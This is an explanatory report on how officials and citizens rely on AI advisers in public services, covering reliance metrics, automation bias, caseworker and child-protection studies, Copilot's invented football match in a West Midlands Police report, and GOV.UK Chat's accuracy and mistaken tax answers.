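Ben loses points in two ways. He follows the adviser a little too seldom, and he sometimes picks the wrong cases in which to follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses by comparing a person's score with three others:

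- The baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always using whichever source is better on average, the person's own first answers or the adviser.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the case and both answers, and chooses the more promising answer each time.
- The constrained benchmark, *R*ₘ, is the best score that this rational person could get if she had to follow the adviser in exactly the same share of disagreements as the real person did.

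If *B* is the real person's score, then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀).

Both losses are fractions of the most that combining a person with an adviser could add, so they measure errors by their consequences. If the person and the adviser were equally bad, the reliance loss would be small however often she followed the adviser, because her choice would hardly affect the results.

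To apply this to the original 100 questions, suppose a rational person could always tell which of two conflicting answers was right. She would score 93, missing only the seven questions where both answers are wrong. The baseline is 85, so there are 8 points to gain. Anna follows the adviser in every disagreement, and the best possible score at that rate of reliance is 85, so all 8 points she loses are reliance loss.

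Ben follows the adviser in 29 of 41 disagreements, when the ideal would be 33. Someone who also followed it 29 times but chose the cases perfectly would score 89. So Ben loses 4 points by following the adviser too rarely and 4 by choosing the wrong cases. After the rule change he loses about 10 points, nearly 9 of them from choosing the wrong cases. Telling him to trust the adviser a bit more or a bit less at that point would do almost nothing for claimants.

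Guo and colleagues use "overreliance" and "underreliance" to describe a person's overall rate of following advice. By this definition, Ben underrelies at first, even though he twice switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If each case is judged separately, he both overrelies and underrelies. Guo and colleagues argue that the case-by-case definition leads researchers into contradictions. For example, a team that does worse than its AI seems to need to rely on it more, yet most of the team's lost points may come from accepting bad advice.

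It is harder to determine how much a rational person could know. If the adviser's errors are random and leave no clue in the case, nobody can pick them out, and the benchmark falls to the baseline of 85. Anna's policy of always following the adviser is then the best one available. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate a range. They calculate the upper limit by assuming that the right choice in every observed case is knowable, and the lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding which source did better in each group.

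The method has been used to re-analyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and the original researchers suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In an agency with similar results, a general warning to be sceptical would help little, and staff would gain more from learning which kinds of question the adviser gets wrong.

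The method can also show that a study could not have answered its question. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person could barely improve on always following it. Similarly, when an agency's AI adviser is far better than its staff, an official's corrections are unlikely to raise accuracy much, though the agency may have other reasons to keep an official in charge.

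### How well researchers measure reliance now

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten measured only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final answers. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that also counts cases where the adviser confirms the person's first answer. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures to use.

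"Overreliance" can also be measured in different ways. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as following incorrect advice, which Anna does in all 15 cases where the adviser is wrong, or 100%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the number of right first answers that the person changes to wrong ones by the number of all disagreements, which gives Anna 8 out of 41, or about 20%. Ben's rate is 60% by the first measure and 5% by the second. A reader who compares overreliance rates from two studies without checking the denominators could easily be misled.

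The participants are a bigger worry for public services. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks they had no experience of, and about a third simulated the AI. Most measured a single session, so they can't show how people rely on a tool after six months of use. Thirteen studies reported a measure of overreliance, but only eight reported one of underreliance. These experiments are good evidence that the measures can distinguish different kinds of reliance, but much weaker evidence about how an experienced caseworker relies on a tool she uses every day.

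Twenty studies also used some form of the two-step design, which Schoeffer and colleagues criticise because many real decisions don't begin with an independent human answer (the recommendation is on the screen from the start) and because people who have already given an answer may cling to it. He and colleagues note that other researchers have used a compulsory first answer as a way to reduce overreliance. The two-step design may well therefore make people look more independent than they would be at work. One alternative is to give some officials the advice from the start and others no advice on the same cases. This shows the average effect of the advice but not which individuals would have changed their minds.

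Reliance on chatbots is also hard to measure because a single reply can contain a correct rule and a mistaken exception, and the user may accept one and reject the other. The conversation may also shape the user's question before anyone has answered it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring how much of a chatbot's text ends up in the user's final version and whether users open its sources. They also suggest calibration curves, which plot how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

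In the earlier example, a chatbot was 97% accurate for most households but 60% accurate for those with an older or disabled member. A caseworker who accepted nine in ten of its answers for both groups would have a flat curve, a clear sign that her reliance did not follow the chatbot's accuracy, whatever she said about trusting it. A curve that rises with accuracy is better but does not prove good judgement, because whether she should accept an answer also depends on how accurate she would be on her own.

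### When there is no right answer

All these measures except agreement, switching and weight of advice require a known correct answer. Eligibility rules often supply one, but a decision about whether to investigate a family may not have a single correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining overreliance in such cases as relying on the AI and failing to get the result one wanted. On its own, this seems too broad a measure of judgement, since a good decision can turn out badly for reasons nobody could foresee.

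In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) take a different approach that does not assess whether decisions are right. They define "algorithmic sensitivity" as the change in the probability of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees a more favourable score for the same person. If officials approved 40% of applicants when they saw the more favourable score and 30% when they saw the less favourable one, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

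Deliberately giving applicants scores that were too low would be unethical, so Lee and colleagues built two models of similar accuracy for a selective US university. They trained one on a single year of past admissions and the other on two years. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and admissions officers saw one of the two, chosen at random.

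Officers admitted far more applicants with high scores than with low ones, but that pattern alone doesn't show that they were following the algorithm. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is consistent with no effect. The officers and the models were probably responding to many of the same strengths in the applications, which is the overlap problem described earlier.

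The result does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, and the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 points. Low sensitivity to the score also does not mean that reliance was well calibrated, because officers who ignored a useful score would be insensitive to it too. The experiment tested how officers responded to differences between two similar models and did not test what they would have done without a score.

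A child protection agency could run the same kind of test with two equally accurate risk scores. If social workers investigated many more families when they happened to see the higher score, the agency would know that some decisions depended on an arbitrary choice of model, even if nobody knew which investigations were right.

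## How officials respond to machine advice

The university's admissions officers barely reacted when an applicant's score changed, but the more common worry is that officials will follow AI advisers too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output and to discount contrary information or stop looking for it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into two classes. An official makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice although other information contradicts it, and an error of omission when she misses a problem, or fails to act on it, because the system did not flag it.

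An official makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice from a machine. For example, a benefits worker might refuse a client's medical transport deduction because a chatbot said it wasn't allowed, even though her screen shows that the client is 67, which is old enough to qualify. An official makes an error of omission when she misses a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a missing payslip in a case that a model scored as low risk. Errors of omission are harder for an agency to find because it usually reviews the cases that the model flagged and has little reason to reopen the others.

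Automation bias is narrower than overreliance. To identify it, researchers need evidence that a person followed wrong advice and either ignored available contrary information or did not look for it.

### Attention, deference and saved effort

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, including lack of attention. A busy official may not notice that the advice conflicts with the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithms and responsibility in organisations, cites evidence that lightening people's mental load reduces the bias.

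An official may also defer to the system. She may notice the conflict but assume that the system is more likely to be right, particularly if she is unsure of her own judgement. She may also find it comfortable to treat the system as responsible for the decision. Giving her more time would not help much in that case.

The third is saved effort, where people use the advice instead of looking things up. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have done this with automated cues. People who expect to answer for a decision tend to examine it more thoroughly, which weakens the bias. Saving effort can still be sensible when an adviser is very accurate.

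People can also rely too little on machine advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong, even when it is still more accurate than a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects which tendency prevails. Most studies of automation bias concern diagnosis, where somebody could in principle establish the truth, while most studies of algorithm aversion concern forecasts, such as who will commit another crime, where every method will sometimes be wrong. If so, officials would tend to rely too much on a chatbot that explains benefit rules and too little on a score that predicts harm to a child, but the evidence does not fit this pattern neatly.

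### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. The researchers made the questions hard on purpose and based them on mistakes that reviewers find in real SNAP cases. Two experts confirmed each answer.

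A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the question and a card describing the client. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion, which appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing it. The researchers had fixed every suggestion in advance to control how often the chatbot was right. They used ten levels of accuracy, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%. They also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment tested whether people could judge a suggestion on sight, not whether they would bother to check it.

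Without chatbot suggestions, caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, when guessing would have given them 20% to 25%. Even a poor chatbot (53% to 73% accurate) raised their average to 57%. They got 73% right with a chatbot that was 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate.

Caseworkers' scores rose in step with the chatbot's accuracy until that accuracy reached about 80%, then began to lag behind. Anyone who had copied every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, about 20 points more than the caseworkers did. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", and it was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. When the chatbot was right every time, caseworkers got 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% in the control group, but they still rejected correct answers to about a third of them.

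The same caseworkers also followed bad advice. Gosciak and colleagues measured its effect on 35 questions for which language models had produced wrong suggestions, comparing caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none. The researchers classed questions as easy or hard by how well the control group did on them.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
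|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

A wrong chatbot suggestion roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy overall. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly without the chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall there as about two-thirds, though a drop from 75% to 30% is closer to three-fifths. The effect is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain because it was measured on only four questions.

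The table allows a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. On a hard question, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 45 points and a wrong one lowers it by about 9, so the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than about 17% of the time. On an easy question, a correct suggestion adds only about 10 points and a wrong one takes away 45, so the chatbot must be right more than about 81% of the time to help.

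This estimate assumes that the chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't affect how caseworkers respond to a given suggestion, which seems to be roughly what happened. The Nava Labs chatbot, which inspired the study, got between 76% and 82% right on sets of questions like those the caseworkers answered. That is easily accurate enough to help with the hard questions, but it might not help at all with the easy ones unless the chatbot is more accurate on those. An agency could reasonably encourage staff to consult such a tool about unusual cases and discourage them from using it for rules they already know.

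Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a poor one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of its suggestions. Those who had agreed with more of the earlier suggestions were more likely to agree with the next one, so the researchers concluded that agreement depended mainly on a person's general inclination to agree. Years of experience and familiarity with chatbots made little difference to accuracy.

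An official who follows advice at a fixed rate, whatever its quality, will accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. If a chatbot is right in 80 cases out of 100, a caseworker who follows 70% of its suggestions in this way will, on average, accept 14 wrong ones and reject 24 correct ones. Telling her to trust the chatbot more would lead her to reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones.

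Caseworkers who thought their chatbot was more accurate scored higher, but that isn't evidence of good judgement. They did well because even the worst chatbot happened to be about as accurate as an unaided caseworker, which meant that following suggestions more often tended to raise anyone's score.

Saving time does not seem to explain how caseworkers responded to the chatbot's suggestions. The typical caseworker spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one, and the small difference in reported effort could be chance. But the researchers had forbidden people to look things up, which removed the most obvious way for a chatbot to save effort. Inattention may have played a part, as 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, though those who passed gave broadly similar results. Gosciak and colleagues favour deference as an explanation for the damage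 from wrong suggestions. Caseworkers may not have been confident enough to overrule the chatbot, even when they would have answered correctly alone. The researchers attribute the rejection of correct suggestions to a lack of trust. Both explanations are plausible because these caseworkers would have got half the questions wrong by themselves, and it is hard to judge an answer without knowing the subject.

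### Advice from people and advice from machines

The Los Angeles experiment compared a chatbot's advice with no advice, so it cannot show whether caseworkers would have treated a colleague's suggestion differently. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc had studied that question earlier, in three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

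In all three experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The researchers reported no automation bias (extra deference to a machine). The third experiment is the most relevant to government because its participants were civil servants.

This finding does not mean that participants relied on the algorithm appropriately. If seven in ten people follow a mistaken prediction from an algorithm, and seven in ten follow the same prediction from an expert, the difference is zero, but most people in both groups have made a mistake. The finding is therefore compatible with the Los Angeles case, where wrong suggestions did a great deal of harm, because gullibility towards advice in general would be enough to explain both. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of judges in Maryland that also fits this explanation. When human errors made a recommended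 sentence for a violent offence too short, judges tended to follow it, though they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too long.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits existing beliefs, such as stereotypes. In their second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

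Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even if the adviser treats all groups alike. For example, an algorithm might wrongly predict poor performance for 10 of every 100 teachers, among both minority teachers and others. If school boards act on eight of those wrong predictions for minority teachers but only five for the others, minority teachers suffer unjust decisions at a 60% higher rate, and an audit of the algorithm alone would not detect the disparity.

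The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but officials might have behaved differently from the earlier participants even without the scandal.

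American courts show signs of selective adherence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports a similar pattern in Virginia, where Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the algorithm's sentencing advice. Judges have information that researchers lack, so these patterns do not prove prejudice, but they are what one would expect if judges found a low score less believable for a Black defendant.

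### Child protection staff and risk scores

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of items of administrative data. When the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

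For a time, a technical fault gave some families' cases the wrong score because database queries returned zeros to the model instead of real counts. No ethics board would allow researchers to introduce such errors deliberately, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to bad scores in real cases. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

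Screeners took the tool into account. The county still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share screeners sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

The officials did not follow the machine's advice blindly, however. When a case had a mandatory label, they sent it for investigation 66% of the time, but only 57% of the time when the label was a mistake. When the screen showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions also seem to have been sound, since more than half of the families they investigated despite an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families with scores in that range.

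Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated more than half of the families given mandatory labels by mistake. What the caller had said probably justified some of those investigations, since a score is only one consideration, but others may have been errors of commission. The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard for comparison because some facts changed after the call, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the database fault.

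Screeners may have coped so well for several reasons. They had heard the call and could open the original records, which still held the information the model was missing. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The lack of an explanation with the score may have helped too, since screeners given a neat summary of the data might not have looked at the records. The Los Angeles caseworkers had none of this information to fall back on. It is unclear whether screeners who have only ever worked with the score would do as well.

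The Allegheny study could not show whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2026) tested this in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They did not have to use the score, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of decisions.

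Children in households with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care and those who didn't. The evidence for the fall in the index is moderate (p = 0.046), so a second trial would be useful.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The model used a family's history but not the current allegation, and workers already had access to nearly all of the information in it. Grimon and Mills found from the discussion notes that the score seemed to turn the teams' attention to what it left out, such as whether a family's circumstances had recently changed. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. With the score, workers may have spent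 less time piecing together the family's history and more time thinking about the new report.

The teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, which brought their investigation rate closer to that of other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so this result should be treated with some caution. In simulations, the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm alone. The advice may have been useful here because it saved effort, which is one of the supposed causes of automation bias.

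### When officials' own judgement makes things worse

Human judgement looks worse at Sweden's public employment service. An algorithm there predicts how likely a jobseeker is to find work and recommends support, such as coaching or training, for those with the worst prospects, but caseworkers can overrule it. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied their decisions in 2022. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, so each caseworker sees a more or less random selection of people, and differences in results between caseworkers can be traced to their decisions.

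On average, caseworkers would have been better at identifying who needed support if they had followed the algorithm. Among the jobseekers they left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Caseworkers who departed from its recommendations more often had lower overall employment among their jobseekers.

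Rambjer found that this apparent underreliance was partly a disagreement about aims. Caseworkers have to give a reason when they reject a recommendation. When the reason was that the person would probably find work anyway, those people did find work more often than a random selection would have. So the caseworkers predicted better than chance, but this doesn't show that they were as good as the algorithm.

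Caseworkers may also have been trying to be fair. The algorithm recommended support for immigrants more often than their prospects warranted, and caseworkers shifted some of that support to people born in Sweden. But employment fell among the Swedish-born and stayed the same among immigrants. Rambjer points out that support may not help people with the worst prospects the most, so even a perfect prediction would not be enough to decide who should get it. A caseworker could reject a recommendation for that reason without doubting the prediction.

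Judges vary a great deal in how well they use their discretion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 American judges, a minority of whom made better bail decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult, which the algorithm did not take into account. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also had extra information, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good sign of future misconduct.

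Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores. Judges often override them, and in Virginia the recommendations had less influence over time. This is good evidence that judges don't obey the scores blindly, but weaker evidence against overreliance in particular cases, because a judge who rejects many recommendations may still accept the wrong ones.

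### Override rates

In three of these studies, officials followed the adviser about equally often. The Los Angeles caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the Allegheny screeners investigated 66% of cases with a mandatory label. In the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, the follow rate was 70%. (Grimon and Mills note that this trial covered only one judge.)

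The results were quite different, and could not have been predicted from the fact that officials overrode the adviser in about 30% of cases. The caseworkers became much more accurate, although they could not tell good suggestions from bad. The screeners departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. In court, the scores did not significantly change the rate of mistaken decisions in either direction.

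An override rate is more informative when an agency also knows how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose the advice is always yes or no and is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If staff override it once, they must have followed at least nine wrong recommendations. If they override it 30 times, they must have rejected at least 20 correct ones. If they override it 10 times, they may still have caught none of the mistakes, though an agency might easily take the matching rates as a sign that oversight is working.

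Clerks in Polish job centres had one of the lowest rates on record of overriding a computer's decision. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 pieces of information, and the group determined what help they could apply for. About 30% of people went into the third group, for which job centres had little to offer. Clerks had the final say, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in early statistics they overrode the result in just under one case in 100.

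Clerks' working conditions seem to explain such a low rate better than the quality of the system or excessive trust in it. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

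Fear of supervisors complicates the idea that accountability reduces automation bias. Officials have a reason to look closely if they must justify every decision, but a reason to agree with the computer if they must justify only their departures from it. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, and they still declined to investigate a third of the cases with that label. Such a requirement therefore does not always stop people from disagreeing, although these screeners had the records and apparently the time to read them.

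Poland's figure also doesn't show the differences between offices. In some, staff effectively let the computer decide, while in others they treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. Sometimes staff adjusted a decision to suit the unemployed person's expectations. They may not have needed an override to do this, because they entered some of the data themselves. For example, a clerk had to match a person's account of the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 set answers. A clerk who wanted a different result could have chosen a different answer, and the log would have shown the clerk agreeing with the computer.

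In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) uses a study of the same system to argue that research has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which officials work. She identifies four influences on how well staff can oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence supports her, since teaching clerks about automation bias would have done little for those with no time to read the file. The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law what data the system could use.

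Colorado's teams show that low agreement can be just as misleading. Having the score did not lead them to investigate more high-scoring children, so an agency that counted how often staff acted on high scores might have concluded that staff were ignoring the tool. Cancelling it for that reason would have been a mistake if the fall in injuries was real.

### West Midlands Police and Copilot

These tools all gave officials a score or a short answer to a question planned in advance. General-purpose assistants can produce a false statement about almost anything. In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England wrote a report on the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. They wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

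The chief constable told members of parliament that the force had not used AI. But *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the chief inspector of constabulary's letter of preliminary findings, records that another interviewee traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable then admitted in a letter to MPs that Copilot was the source, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* records that the chair of the parliamentary committee that looked into the affair later said the force had not authorised the use of AI at the time.

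The invented match did not cause the local safety advisory group's original decision. The group advised Aston Villa on 16 October to give no tickets to away fans, and the report with the false match is dated 24 October. However, the group's chair said the report would be the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Cooke also found that the force's reasons included the potential for protests, which had nothing to do with Copilot.

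The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, according to an extract published by Roch Valley Radio. Senior officers repeated this inaccurate information to the advisory group and the committee. Cooke found several exaggerations about Amsterdam in a letter the force sent on 10 October, before the group gave its advice. If any of these came from Copilot, it may have had some influence on the ban, but Cooke's letter does not link them to Copilot.

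Repeating the false match was an error of commission. Skipping the check was not sensible, because finding out whether two clubs played each other on a given date takes a minute or two and the consequences of getting it wrong were plainly serious. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, so nobody had properly validated it.

He also concluded that confirmation bias about the fans' behaviour had influenced the force's assessment. This resembles selective adherence, since officers who already expected trouble had little reason to question a claim that supported their view. But many of the report's errors did not come from the chatbot. For example, the police misreported what Dutch officers had told them, writing that 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam when the figure in their own records was about 2,000. Officers who exaggerated what was in their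 own notes would probably not have closely checked chatbot output that was wrong in the same direction. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff.

Once Copilot's answer was in a police report, readers could not see where it came from. The chair of the advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The group's members might have been wary of a chatbot's account of a football match, but they received this one in a report from a police commander.

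## How citizens come to rely on AI for dealings with the state

The advisory group in Birmingham could at least have asked the police where their claims came from. A citizen who asks a government chatbot a tax question usually has nobody to ask where the answer came from, and has to judge it largely by how it looks.

### What a citizen has to go on

Suppose a woman owns a house that she doesn't live in and wants to give it to her sister. She asks GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot in the British government's app, whether she will owe capital gains tax, which people pay on the profit from an asset. A confident answer in plain English appears within seconds, and she may remember asking about something else last month and coming to no harm, but all of this would be the same if the answer were wrong.

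People who tried early versions of GOV.UK Chat took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Some believed that the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought that only their own badly worded questions could cause mistakes, or that they would spot any mistake themselves. After the designers labelled the chatbot "experimental", gave it an informal look and added a series of messages about the risk of error, just under 80% of research participants understood that it could be inaccurate. Earlier tests had produced much lower figures, but the researchers had asked the question differently, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

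These users' trust was understandable, because people have good reason to trust GOV.UK's published pages, which staff write and check. But the chatbot composes new text from those pages, and no official reads each answer before the user does. Users therefore extend their trust in the pages to a chatbot that can fail in other ways.

The psychologist David Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that language models are persuasive partly because they are "just good clear explainers". Clear explanations help people who struggle with official prose, but a wrong answer can be just as clear. A voter in the same article relied on a chatbot for election research without fully trusting it. He said that it felt easier but that he wasn't sure everything was correct, and he felt "a bit lazy".

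A citizen's own experience is a weak guide to a chatbot's accuracy because most people ask so few questions. In the seven weeks after GOV.UK Chat quietly became available on 26 March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, or about two each, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, 81% of people who ask two questions will get two right answers. If it is right only 76% of the time, 58% will. Most users of either chatbot would therefore get only right answers, and could not tell from experience which one they had used.

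Even this assumes that people find out when an answer is wrong. The woman with the house might not learn of the mistake until the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), contacts her months later. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit and they don't apply, they may never find out, because no agency will assess their case.

### What 90% accuracy means

GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude models to write answers from guidance on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, which the agency credits to its data scientists and to better underlying models. GOV.UK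 Chat officially launched on 14 May 2026.

Subject experts and automated tools, including language models acting as judges, score GOV.UK Chat's answers. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, among them whether GOV.UK sources support every fact and whether the answer includes all necessary details. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers they reject address only part of the question. The 10% of answers that fall short are therefore not all false, but an incomplete answer can do as much damage as a false one if it omits the exception that applies to the user.

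The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, then 100 questions within its scope would produce about 79 accurate answers and 9 inaccurate ones, and 12 would go unanswered. Users who get no answer are inconvenienced, but they at least know that they have to look elsewhere.

Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot draws on general guidance and not on HMRC's manuals, which explain the rules in more detail. An answer could therefore match the guidance perfectly and still leave out a tax rule that appears only in a manual.

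An average accuracy of 90% means very little for a person with an unusual case. The chatbot in the earlier example was 93.3% accurate overall but only 60% accurate for older and disabled clients. The Open Data Institute tested general-purpose chatbots on questions about government and found them mostly accurate but highly variable, with a "long tail" of poor answers. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a different system, report that it scores higher than widely used commercial assistants on government questions, but its overall average doesn't rule out a similar tail.

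She may not know that her case is unusual. Giving a house to a sister sounds simpler than selling it, since no money changes hands.

### Outside tests of the tax answers

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat about a gift like this when it tested the chatbot in May 2026. The chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would arise. The group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that tax law generally treats a gift as if the owner had sold the asset at its market value. Suppose the woman bought the house as an investment for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000. She would generally have a gain of £100,000, even though she received nothing, and would have to pay any tax from other money.

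Another answer was right only for some people. The testers asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. The answer began with a firm no. That is correct if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so another £2,500 from a part-time job could change the result. The answer later included advice to check the threshold and a link to the right guidance, but the group worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

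GOV.UK Chat had a similar problem with childcare. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle criticised some of the chatbot's answers in The Times. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes one exchange about a person on £99,000 whose income was to rise by £1,000. The chatbot reportedly answered that they would still be eligible for tax-free childcare because no upper limit affected them at that level. Parents lose the benefit once their adjusted net income exceeds £100,000, so this person might still be eligible at exactly £100,000, but they would have no warning that another pound could cost them the whole benefit.

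In both the pension and childcare examples, the user left out something they had no reason to think relevant. GOV.UK Chat's developers had already taught it to ask clarifying questions when a query is ambiguous, but a question about a £33,000 pension looks ambiguous only to someone who knows that other income counts.

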